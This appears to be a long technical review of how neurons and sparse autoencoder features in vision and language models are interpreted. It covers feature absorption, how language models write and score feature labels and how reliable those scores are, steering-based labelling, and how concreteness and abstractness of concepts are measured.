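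*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to split neurons in image models. Suppose a neuron has weights of 2 and 3 on two units in the previous layer. One image gives those units activations of 6 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 4. The neuron's activation is 12 both times, but the units contribute 12 and 0 for the first image and 0 and 12 for the second, so the images belong in different groups. DUNE then replaces the neuron with one smaller unit per group and divides the original weights among these units. The new weights add up to the originals, so together the units reproduce the neuron's activation exactly.

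In tests on several image models, including DINOv2, DUNE's units were about as monosemantic as those from the best existing methods, or more so. DUNE still starts with the strongest activations in one collection of images, so it can't find a meaning that doesn't appear there.

### Features in place of neurons

A more common response is to study sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Templeton and colleagues checked whether the features merely duplicated individual neurons. In a random sample of features, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Features were also easier to interpret than neurons, both in an automated comparison and when the researchers inspected 50 of each themselves.

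PRISM's results are more mixed. The five descriptions of a feature were most alike for autoencoder features from Gemma, which suggests that these features have narrower meanings. But the best labels for autoencoder features in two models scored only 54% and 57%, compared with 85% for neurons in GPT-2 XL. This isn't a clean comparison, because the neurons and features came from different models. Ranking passages by average activation may also work particularly badly for features that are active on only a few tokens. Even so, a feature can have consistent examples and a label that predicts its activations poorly.

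*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a feature counts as polysemantic depends on human vocabulary. The inputs that activate a feature always form a set. People call the feature monosemantic if they have a word for that set and polysemantic if they need two.

They also prove that adding features can't always solve the problem. In a standard autoencoder, the inputs that activate a feature all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If the feature is active at two points, it must be active everywhere between them, including on any other concept that lies there. Requiring several features to be active at once narrows the region, but the region still includes everything between any two of its points. The proof shows that this problem is geometrically possible, but not how often real concepts are arranged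 this way.

### Properties that occur together

A feature with only one meaning can still be hard to identify if what it represents usually appears alongside something else. Ju and colleagues give the example of fireboats, which are often photographed spraying jets of water. A feature for the boat and a feature for the jet could have nearly identical top examples.

More examples of the same kind don't help much. If 98% of fireboat photographs included a water jet, a random set of 20 would have about a two-in-three chance of including no exception. A page of top examples is even less likely to show whether the feature responds to the boat or the jet. If it responds to the jet, a fireboat without one won't be on the page, and the reader won't notice that it's missing. A garden fountain among the top examples would be a useful clue, but one can appear only if the corpus contains fountains and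 the feature is active enough on them.

The same problem occurs in text, where a label can describe the grammar or topic of the examples even though the feature responds to one word. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as third-person singular verbs. Text written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all. The trigger was "Hates", a third-person singular verb, in film titles. New text containing such titles activated the feature more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia.

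Another feature was labelled as web development instructions, but it also failed to activate on text written to match its label. Its examples came from a much narrower subject, the programming language Dart and a package for it called Flutter. Both labels were true of the examples but far too broad, and writing new text was enough to expose the mistake. Separating an idea from the cue words that usually express it is harder, because the new text has to contain one without the other.

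### Silent where it should be active

A feature can also stay inactive on inputs that clearly match its label. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that seemed to respond to words beginning with S. It detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean it activated on all of them and nothing else. Yet it did not activate on the word "short", although the model can spell the word and a simple classifier could identify its first letter from the same layer's activity.

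A second feature, active on variants of "short", supplied the missing information. The component of its output direction along the direction for S was only about a fifth as large as the first feature's, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Removing this feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers removed its S component first, removing the rest had no significant effect.

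They call this feature absorption, and it follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activity for "short" is the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, $s$ for beginning with S and $t$ for the word itself. With one feature for each, both active at 1, the penalty is proportional to

$$1 \times \lVert s \rVert + 1 \times \lVert t \rVert = 2$$

If the "short" feature instead has the output direction $s + t$, it can rebuild the activity alone, and the penalty is proportional to

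$$1 \times \lVert s + t \rVert = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

Both solutions give a perfect reconstruction, so training favours the second. The S feature then stops activating on "short" but still activates on other words.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with an initial S, the autoencoder learned to detect the general feature except when the specific one was present. The general feature was present in the data every time the specific one was, so the exception didn't come from the data.

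Top examples can't show any of this. Every example for the first feature begins with S, and every example for the second is the word "short", so a reader would conclude that the first detects the letter and the second detects only the word. The examples look especially convincing in very sparse autoencoders, where nearly all the tokens that activated a letter feature began with that letter, but the feature didn't activate on many other tokens that also began with it.

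To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues counted the words whose first letter the classifier identified correctly, but for which the letter features did not activate and one other feature carried the information. In a simple version of such a count, from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the absorption rate is 30% if other features cover three of a concept's ten cases. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and some for two other small models. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders.

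The true rate of absorption is probably higher than the measured rate, which includes only cases where the letter features were completely inactive and a single other feature had a dominant effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, therefore also counts partial absorption and cases where several features contribute to the effect. Most of the evidence is about spelling, because first letters are easy to check. The argument from the sparsity penalty applies to any general concept with specific cases, such as mammals and pigs, but the correct answer is harder to check for a concept like deception.

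Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder divides one feature into several narrower ones. In another Gemma autoencoder, one feature responded to words beginning with a capital L and another to words beginning with a small l, a distinction any reader could work out from the examples. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes that a single "San Francisco" feature became two in an autoencoder four times as large, and eleven in one with 34 million features. Splits like these can be inconvenient, but the resulting features have recognisable meanings, whereas an exception for "short" is arbitrary.

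The most widely tested remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested sets of features, from a small set to the full one. The smallest set has to rebuild the activity without the others, which encourages it to keep general features intact. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this design substantially reduced absorption in SAEBench's tests on Gemma-2-2B, but didn't guarantee that the same useful features would appear in every training run. *C²R* (2026) argues that the design makes reconstruction less accurate, and proposes penalising redundant activations directly.

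These remedies address a feature's failure to activate, but a reader also needs to know which features are related. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that earlier hierarchical autoencoders, including Matryoshka ones, can learn both general and specific features without recording which specific features belong to which general one. The page for the "words beginning with S" feature would still have no link to the feature for "short".

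## How labels are written from examples and scored

Language models write most of the labels on feature pages and also score them. OpenAI researchers introduced this procedure for single neurons in 2023, and others soon applied it to sparse autoencoder features. Papers now often use average label scores to argue that one autoencoder has more interpretable features than another, so it matters what the scores measure and how reliable they are.

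### From examples to a label

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) use a typical version of the procedure. One language model, the explainer, receives the ten passages that most activate a feature, with the active tokens marked. It is instructed to describe what the passages share in one or two specific sentences, or to state that the pattern is unclear. Another model, the scorer, then receives the label and some passages without the activations, and predicts where the feature is active.

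An explainer shown only the top-activating passages tends to write a short, specific label that misses the weaker activations. If it is shown passages from the whole activation range, it may write a label that is too broad.

### Four scores for one label

Suppose a feature responds to the name "Robert" and usually more weakly to "Bob", and the explainer labels it "the name Robert". For the simulation score, the scorer predicts the activation of each token on a scale of 0 to 10. In the passage "Robert met his brother Bob", the actual activations $a$ are 8, 0, 0, 0 and 4. Going by the label, the scorer predicts values $p$ of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The score is the correlation between the two lists:

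$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}} = \frac{56}{\sqrt{51.2 \times 80}} = 0.875$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they are no better than guesses.

An example with ten passages illustrates the other scores. Five passages activate the feature, of which four mention Robert and one mentions only Bob. The other five mention neither name.

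| Score | The scorer's task | Result for "the name Robert" | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict each token's activation | 0.88 | 0 |
| Detection | Decide whether each passage fits the label | Accepts 4 of 5 active passages and rejects all 5 inactive ones: (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens fit the label | Accepts 4 of 5 correct markings and rejects 4 of 5 wrong ones: (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.80 | 0.5 |
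| Purity | Rate how clearly each passage expresses the label | (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/5)/4 = 0.89 | About 0.53 |

In the fuzzing test, the scorer wrongly accepts a marking on the surname after "Robert". To calculate purity, researchers drop the passages that only partly express the label and rank the rest from highest to lowest activation. For each passage that fits the label, they calculate what share of the passages up to and including it fit, then average these shares. In this example, the Bob passage ranks third and doesn't fit the label, so the shares are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/5.

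All four scores are high, although the label leaves out Bob. To notice the omission, someone would have to look at the individual errors.

### Why a match with the top examples is not enough

Many studies use a simpler test, in which human raters see the top examples and rate how well the label fits them. This measures recall, the share of activating inputs that match the label, but only for the strongest activations. It doesn't measure precision, the share of matching inputs that activate the feature.

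Suppose a feature is active on exactly the 400 images that show dogs in a collection of 50,000, and 8,000 of the images show animals. The label "animal" fits every top example, so its recall is 100%, but its precision is only 5%. If activation is treated as on or off, "dog" has a correlation of 1 with the feature over the whole collection, while "animal" has a correlation of 0.21.

The detection score includes inactive inputs, but when these are chosen at random, it barely penalises a label that is too broad, such as "animal". About 15% of the inactive images show other animals, which the scorer would wrongly accept, but the label would still score about 0.92. A harder test would use inactive images that resemble the active ones, such as images of cats and foxes.

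*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the correlation, over all input images, between the neuron's activation and whether the image shows what the label describes. People have to judge what each image shows, and collecting those judgments for every image in a large collection would cost about $600 for a single label.

They reduce the cost by choosing images that affect the correlation most. A random sample is a poor choice because it may contain no lizards at all when the label is "lizard". They therefore use SigLIP to guess whether each image fits the label, and sample image $i$ with a probability

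$$q_i \propto \lvert \tilde a_i\, \tilde c_i + 0.001 \rvert$$

Here $\tilde a_i$ is the activation and $\tilde c_i$ is SigLIP's estimate, each measured in standard deviations from its own average. The small constant gives every image some chance of selection. An image with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much, which corrects for the uneven sampling. This method needed about one thirtieth as many images as random sampling to reach the same accuracy, both in simulations and in a test with real raters on five neurons.

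The other difficulty is that raters on Amazon's crowdsourcing site were wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard, raters with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the ratings with a starting estimate of how likely the label is to fit. If that estimate is 1%, two "yes" ratings and one "no" raise the probability to only about 6%, and three "yes" ratings raise it to about 75%, whereas a majority vote would treat the label as certain in both cases.

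The starting estimate can also come from SigLIP, but this adds a model's judgement to a test meant to rely on humans. Together, the two techniques cut the cost of a large comparison from $108,000 to $720. The best labels for neurons in two vision models were weighted lists of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". They did better than recent labels written by language models, at least some of which were based only on the top images.

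### Scores that change with the draw

Label scores are useful for comparing autoencoders only if a feature gets about the same score each time. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this on up to 267 features at a time from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They varied the corpus (two general text collections, Wikipedia, and computer code), the draw (which ten of the top 100 passages they used), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) and the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases). They also compared three autoencoder designs. The table shows the percentage of variation in scores that came from each source, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

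| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The four choices of procedure together account for far more variation than the autoencoder's design. Adding four sources together exaggerates the gap, but the corpus and the draw each account for more variation than the design in every row. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for some cells, but the pattern is the same.

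The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The "between" variance is how much scores differ between features, and the "within" variance is how much one feature's score changes between repeats. Reliability is near 1 if each feature keeps its own score, and near 0 if one feature's scores vary as much as scores from different features. Across draws, the reliability of simulation was effectively zero, at −0.02 on Pythia and −0.05 on Apertus. Purity was no more reliable, and detection reached only 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus.

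Paraphrasing the label mattered much less. Simulation and detection had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.93 across wordings, so the scorer mostly responds to what the label means. However, the same model wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may have made the scores look more stable than they are. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, but its averages were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, so it may have measured very little in this set-up.

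A feature's score can change even when its label doesn't. For one feature, three of the five draws produced the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The difference must therefore come from the scoring step, and van der Ben's team attributes it to the passages used there. Their published prompt also has the scorer give one number per text instead of one per token, and a correlation over a handful of texts can vary widely by chance.

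Something systematic, in addition to chance, seems to have made some draws harder than others. On Pythia, the average simulation score over all the features was 0.52 for one draw and −0.12 for another, although random differences between passages should largely cancel out over so many features. The five draws also ranked in the same order on Apertus, from 0.46 down to −0.13. The near-zero reliability may therefore overstate how much ordinary random sampling matters.

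The draw affected features' scores unequally, so their ranking changed too. On average, the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw shared fewer than one feature with the top ten on another, which is what chance would produce. After paraphrasing, roughly seven of the top ten stayed the same on Pythia and nine on Apertus. Someone who picks the "most interpretable" features from a single draw for a steering experiment may be choosing them almost at random.

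Differences between corpora are harder to interpret, since a feature may have a clear meaning in Wikipedia articles and hardly be active on code. But simulation was also unstable between the two collections of general text. Stable scores can also be misleading. The explainer labelled one Apertus feature as headings and titles, physical properties of objects, attribution of statements, or assembly language, depending on the corpus, yet the simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. As with the BERT neuron whose theme changed between corpora, each label seemed to fit the text it was based on.

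These results show that one corpus and one draw are too little evidence to tell whether all autoencoder designs are equally interpretable. The experiments used only one scorer and one layer of each model, so the exact shares may not carry over to other set-ups.

### What a paper should report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that any paper using label scores should state at least:

- the corpus, with its name, size and subject matter
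- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them, such as ten from the top 100
- the number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability, either the reliability coefficient or how far the top-ranked features overlap between repeats.

To measure stability, they recommend repeating the procedure with several draws, the least demanding option. They treat a reliability below 0.5, or an overlap less than twice the level expected by chance, as a warning. The list leaves out the scorer, although they acknowledge that the choice of scorer can change the results. A paper should also name the scorer model and say how the inactive examples were chosen. Passing the check shows that the scores are consistent, but a wrong label can still score well every time.

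### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether a high label score shows that an autoencoder has learned real features. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while keeping some of the directions at or near random values. In one version, the output directions stayed at their random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each output direction could move, but only within about 37 degrees of its starting direction. In another, the encoder's directions, which determine what activates each feature, stayed random.

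GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each of 200 features from up to 15 top passages. It then used the label to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the feature. Half of them did, at varying strengths. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88, while guessing would score 0.50. The gaps were similarly small on other common tests. The soft-frozen version also did about as well as the trained one when researchers used features to change one fact about a city while leaving others alone.

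This seriously undermines the label score as proof of a meaningful autoencoder, but the soft-frozen version is far from random. Its encoder trained freely, and the label score depends only on what activates a feature. The 37-degree limit also leaves the output directions considerable room to change during training. The random encoder is the stricter test, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Still, 30% is a lot for features with untrained directions. Autoencoders can also produce features with good labels from a language model with random weights, so a high score doesn't show that the language model has learned anything.

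Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction, like a high label score, therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has learned the true features. They suggest using the partly random versions as a minimum standard, because clearly beating them is stronger evidence that an autoencoder has learned something.

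### From passages to pictures

The explainer reads text, so applying the procedure to images requires describing them in words. Chiaburu and colleagues divide each image into a grid of 16 squares and use a captioning model to describe each square. The explainer is given the captions from five highly activating images, along with the feature's activation on each square, and writes a label. It then predicts the activations for five more highly activating images and five random ones, again from captions. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, as in simulation.

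When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carry useful information. In their survey on the "branches" and "water" features, the model's scores on individual images correlated at 0.62 with those of 16 participants. The survey used only 14 images, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the score reflects how well people understand features in general.

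The captioning model was instructed to describe only the textures, shapes and colours in each square. A feature for danger or celebration would be hard to recognise from such captions, and they might not capture a feature that depends on the arrangement of the whole scene at all. A low score can therefore result from the captions rather than the feature.

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated label scores and several other common measures for 27 combinations of autoencoder design, vision model and image collection. One of the other measures, the monosemanticity score, is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. It did not correlate strongly with the label score, and neither score correlated strongly with reconstruction accuracy or sparsity. Only three pairs of measures were strongly correlated, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what the theory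 behind sparse autoencoders would suggest.

Those correlations compare averages for whole autoencoders, so the measures could still agree on individual features. The 27 combinations also include only three designs, each with its own nearly constant level of sparsity. Even so, researchers who used different measures to choose an autoencoder could easily choose different ones.

### Finding out what went wrong

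A low label score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning or that the explainer missed it. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive tool, to help people tell these cases apart. It shows three labels from different explainers next to the feature's examples, which come from all levels of activation. The user assigns each feature to one of five categories:

| Category | What the user finds |
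|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels describe the pattern in the examples |
| Missed syntax | The labels leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word |
| Missed context | The labels leave out a shared topic, field or tone |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary |

Missed syntax and missed context are failures of the explainer, and a better prompt might correct them. Noisy activation and incoherent splitting come from the autoencoder, so rewriting the label won't help. In one split pair, one feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except "state", which activated the other. Both labels described their own examples accurately, and an expert saw the problem only by comparing the two. This looks much like the absorption of "short"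 by a separate feature.

Three experts each spent about two hours using DECODE on an autoencoder with 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B. Each put 85 to 106 features into a final category by hand, and a classifier extended their decisions to the rest. By these estimates, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained and 43% to 46% were noisy. Few fell into the other categories.

The totals are uncertain because the classifier was not very accurate. The researchers compared the results with a set of 233 features that one of them had labelled with help from an AI model. Averaged over the five categories, the experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. All three experts agreed that noise was the main problem, but the split between missed syntax and missed context varied widely.

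The comparison also showed that label scores can miss noisy features. A procedure that sorted features by fixed thresholds, mainly on their label scores, recognised only 10% of the noisy features, while the experts recognised 67% to 87%. The procedure classified 58% of the noisy features as "well explained". A label can evidently help a scorer separate active from inactive passages even when a careful reader sees no coherent pattern.

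People also make mistakes with such a tool. One expert, who read the explainers' shared phrases before the examples, later reversed three decisions. For one feature, the word "missing" had led the expert to look for too narrow a pattern, but on a closer look, phrases such as "citation omitted" also fitted. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the examples first.

### Labelling a feature by steering

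All of these labels start from inputs that activate the feature. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, start from the feature's effect instead. They use models that combine a vision network with a language model, such as Google's Gemma 3. The model receives a blank white image, and the researchers add the feature's output direction $d_i$ to the activity $h$ at every patch in one layer of the vision network:

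$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, d_i$$

They add the feature at a strength $\alpha$, chosen by testing a separate set of 500 features. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the language model is asked to describe a blank picture, so any content in its description should come from the added feature. Adding random directions of the same length gave much worse labels, so the descriptions aren't just guesses prompted by the question.

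To test a label, the researchers had an image generator draw pictures that match it and checked whether these activated the feature more than random photographs did. This tests precision, which ratings of top examples don't measure, but it depends on the generator drawing what the label describes. In Gemma 3, the generated picture activated the feature more 68% of the time for steering labels and 79% for labels written from five top images with heatmaps. The figure was 84% for labels written from the same images while the feature was amplified.

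Steering alone gives worse labels on average, but it avoids the common mistake of naming something that only appears alongside the feature. For one feature, the model labelled the top images "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, tangled branches with small, dark berries. The birds probably appeared in the top images only because birds sit on branches.

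To see how often this happens, Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 Gemma 3 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their labels matched the active regions. Labels from images with heatmaps named an animal for 125 features that steering had labelled as background. Since they picked the largest differences, the typical rate is probably much lower. Amplifying the feature while showing the images reduced the number only to 116. Covering the inactive parts of the images reduced it to 23, so most of these mistakes came from showing the explainer parts that the feature did not respond to. However, labels from covered images scored 72% in the test with generated pictures, which was lower than the score for labels from heatmaps.

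Labels written from examples can miss a feature's weaker activations and anything absent from the corpus, and they can fail to separate the feature's subject from its usual surroundings. Steering amplifies one feature at every patch of a blank image, and a language model describes the effect. This needs no corpus and avoids confusion with the surroundings, but it uses only the feature's output direction, and a feature's effect can differ from what activates it. Steering also creates a state that no photograph would produce, in which a feature that normally works in combination with others may have no recognisable effect. The language model can describe only what it has words for, although larger models wrote better labels.

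The two methods fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is useful evidence that a label is right. Labels from top images did better in the tests with generated pictures the more closely they matched the steering labels. If the two labels differ, the feature needs a closer look, but the difference doesn't show which label is right.

A single label can fit more than one interpretation of a feature. Steering produced the label "Blurred, out-of-focus background creating a sense of depth and indistinctness" for one feature. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the feature represents depth, but call the evidence anecdotal. Blur is visible in the pixels, whereas a viewer infers depth from blur and other cues. A feature for either one could produce this label, and telling them apart would require testing the feature on sharp photographs of deep scenes and blurred photographs of flat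 ones.

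## What makes one concept more abstract than another

Most people would call depth a more abstract concept than blur because a viewer has to infer it, it isn't visible in any small part of a picture, and it applies to many kinds of scene. These reasons belong to different scales of abstractness. There are at least five such scales, and a concept can be high on one and low on another, but discussions of features often treat them as one.

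### Five senses of "abstract"

A concept can be abstract because people can't perceive what it refers to. They can see and touch a chair, for example, but not justice. A concept can also be abstract because it is general. The concept of furniture covers chairs, tables and beds, so it leaves out most of what makes a chair look like a chair.

Three other senses of abstractness matter for features inside a network. A feature may be independent of surface form, responding to the same idea in different wording or with a different appearance. It may depend on wide context, as the uncertainty feature in Gemma-2-2B does. It may also represent a concept that the network needs a lot of computation to detect.

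The table places four concepts on each scale, for a feature in an image model. The placements are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Sense of "abstract" | Order from least to most abstract |
|---|---|
| Distance from the senses | Striped texture, chair and furniture (tied); justice |
| Generality | Chair; furniture; striped texture and justice (hard to separate) |
| Independence from appearance | Striped texture; chair; furniture; justice |
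| Dependence on wide context | Striped texture; chair and furniture (tied); justice |
| Computation needed | Striped texture; chair; furniture; justice |

Striped texture changes position the most. Stripes are easy to see, but they occur on zebras, shirts and road crossings, which have almost nothing else in common. Furniture ties with chair in two rows because anyone looking at a chair is looking at furniture, and one chair is enough to show that furniture is present. Detecting furniture may still take more computation than detecting a chair, since the network has to recognise chairs, tables and beds and combine the results.

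The rows for appearance and computation agree here, but they can differ. Counting the stripes on a shirt takes more computation than noticing them, but both depend equally on what the shirt looks like.

A language model feature that responds only to the word "justice" needs a single token, hardly any computation and one exact wording, so justice can rank lowest in the last three rows of the table. A reader can judge the concept's abstractness from the label "justice", but not the feature's.

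### Rating words for concreteness

Psychologists usually measure distance from the senses by asking people to rate words. The most widely used ratings come from *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2013), which covers 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions. More than 4,000 online participants rated words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), with about 25 ratings for each word. The researchers told participants that a concrete word refers to something they can experience through their senses or actions, and is easiest to explain by pointing or demonstrating. For example, a person can explain "couch" by pointing to one, but needs other words to explain "justice".

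The researchers wanted participants to consider all the senses, but the ratings mostly reflect sight and touch. They correlated at 0.45 with how strongly people experience a word's meaning by sight and 0.41 by touch, but −0.26 by hearing. "Deafening" received 1.41, the same as "equality". At the other end, "dozen" received 4.66 and "month" 4.20, perhaps because people thought of eggs and calendars.

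An average near the middle of the scale is especially hard to interpret. If half the raters give a word 1 and the other half give it 5, the average is 3, although nobody thought the word was moderately concrete. *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables* (Pollock, 2017) found that this kind of disagreement is typical of words with mid-scale averages. Among 14,592 nouns in the collection, only a handful had an average near 3 and a standard deviation even slightly below 1. Raters agreed much more about words near the ends of the scale, especially the concrete end.

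Some of the disagreement probably comes from words with several meanings, such as Pollock's example "deed", which can be a legal document or a heroic act. Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues, in *How polysemy affects concreteness ratings*, warn that a rating for a word on its own may combine a literal meaning with a metaphorical one. Montefinese, Gregori and colleagues (2023), in *CONcreTEXT norms*, therefore collected ratings for English and Italian words in context. Context matters for grading features too, because features respond to words in context. A list of ratings for isolated words would give the same grade to a feature for deeds in property law and a feature for good deeds.

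A related measure, imageability, is how easily a word brings a mental picture to mind. In practice, it adds little to concreteness as a guide to whether a picture could explain a feature. The two measures had a correlation of 0.88 in *Specificity ratings for English data* (Ravelli, Bolognesi and Caselli, 2024), and Pollock found the same disagreement in the middle of the imageability scale.

### Separating concreteness from generality

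Researchers call the opposite of generality specificity. One way to measure it is to use WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy with "entity" at the top. Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, tried three formulas, the simplest of which is

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{1 + d}{20}$$

Here $d$ is the number of more general categories above the word, and 20 is the maximum depth of the hierarchy. A word with four categories above it scores 0.25, and a word with nine above it scores 0.5.

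Across 13,518 nouns, this measure had a correlation of 0.35 with concreteness, and the other two formulas gave about 0.27. Even at 0.35, specificity accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in concreteness.

Part of the gap may come from errors in the measure. The program used the first meaning WordNet lists for each word. For "tablespoon", that meaning is the amount a tablespoon holds, which WordNet classifies as an abstraction.

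Ravelli and colleagues therefore asked people to judge specificity directly. Since a word is specific only in comparison with others, they showed participants four words at a time and asked for the most specific and the most generic. In the practice question, the right answers were "muffin" and "object". The usual score for this method is

$$s = \frac{n_{\text{specific}} - n_{\text{generic}}}{n}$$

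where $n$ is the number of times people judged a group containing the word. With 1,034 words in 2,068 groups, each word appeared in about eight groups, and at least ten people judged each group. A word that people chose as most specific 60 times out of 80 and as most generic 4 times would score 0.70.

The correlation between specificity and concreteness rose to 0.55, so concrete words tend to be more specific, but many words don't fit this pattern. The table gives an example of each combination, with specificity first and concreteness second, both rescaled from 0 to 1.

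| | Specific | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | maggot (1.00, 0.99) | body (0.20, 0.99) |
| Abstract | neurotic (0.80, 0.16) | knowledge (0.00, 0.13) |

Some combinations of concreteness and specificity are more common than others. When Bolognesi and colleagues put both measures on a five-point scale, 2,627 nouns scored below 2.5 on both, including "idea" and "belief". Only ten nouns, among them "monotheism" and "summons", scored above 3 for specificity and below 3 for concreteness. Typical concrete and abstract words, such as "banana" and "idea", therefore usually differ in generality too. If a model handles them differently in a test, either property could be the reason. Bolognesi similarly suggests in *Beyond concreteness* that experiments on whether people process concrete words more easily have given mixed results because researchers overlooked specificity.

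In *A Context-Sensitive and Non-Linguistic Approach to Abstract Concepts*, Langland-Hassan and Davis (2022) argue that concreteness ratings don't measure either perceptibility or specificity well. These properties don't always go together. Organisms are easy to see but vary enormously, and the number seven is a single thing that can't be seen. In their view, people can either perceive a kind of thing or not, so a five-point scale must be measuring something else as well. They also cite the ratings' low correlations with specificity, but a good measure of perceptibility need not track specificity. The equal scores for "deafening" and "equality" are stronger evidence of a problem.

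Langland-Hassan and Davis propose grading each task instead of each concept, because the same concept can require more or less abstraction depending on what a person has to compare. This applies to the tests in which viewers study a unit's examples and choose between two new pictures. Suppose the unit responds to furniture. A viewer who has seen nine chairs needs very little abstraction to choose a chair over a dog, but one who has seen beds, lamps and wardrobes first has to notice what they have in common. A high score on the version with only chairs wouldn't show that viewers had understood the unit as a detector of furniture.

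### Levels of description for images

Word ratings are of little use for properties like the angle of a line or the balance of a composition. Art historians and librarians have long divided what a person can say about a picture into levels instead.

In 1939 the art historian Erwin Panofsky distinguished three levels of meaning in pictures. At the first, a viewer recognises objects and events from everyday experience, such as a woman holding scales. At the second, the viewer uses knowledge of conventions to identify her as Justice. The third and deepest level is what the picture reveals about the beliefs of the society that produced it. Sara Shatford adapted this scheme for picture libraries in the 1980s by separating what a picture is of from what it is about. A picture can be of something generic, such as a bridge, or something specific, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and it can be about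 engineering or ambition.

Panofsky's levels begin with recognisable objects, so they have no place for a feature that responds to stripes. Alejandro Jaimes and Shih-Fu Chang added that lower range in a ten-level scheme called the Pyramid. Columbia University's *A Multi-Level Pyramid for Classifying Visual Information Attributes* divides it into syntax, which is form, and semantics, which is meaning. Jörgensen, Jaimes and colleagues (2001), in *A conceptual framework and empirical research for classifying visual descriptors*, evaluated the scheme and list four levels of form and six of meaning. A photograph of the gilded statue of Justice on the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, could have a description at every level:

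| | Level | Description of the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Type or technique | Colour photograph |
| | Global distribution | Mostly grey, with some gold |
| | Local structure | A thin straight line |
| | Composition | One upright figure in the centre |
| Meaning | Generic object | A statue |
| | Generic scene | A city skyline |
| | Specific object | The statue of Justice on the Old Bailey |
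| | Specific scene | Central London |
| | Abstract object | The scales as a symbol of weighing evidence |
| | Abstract scene | The authority of the law |

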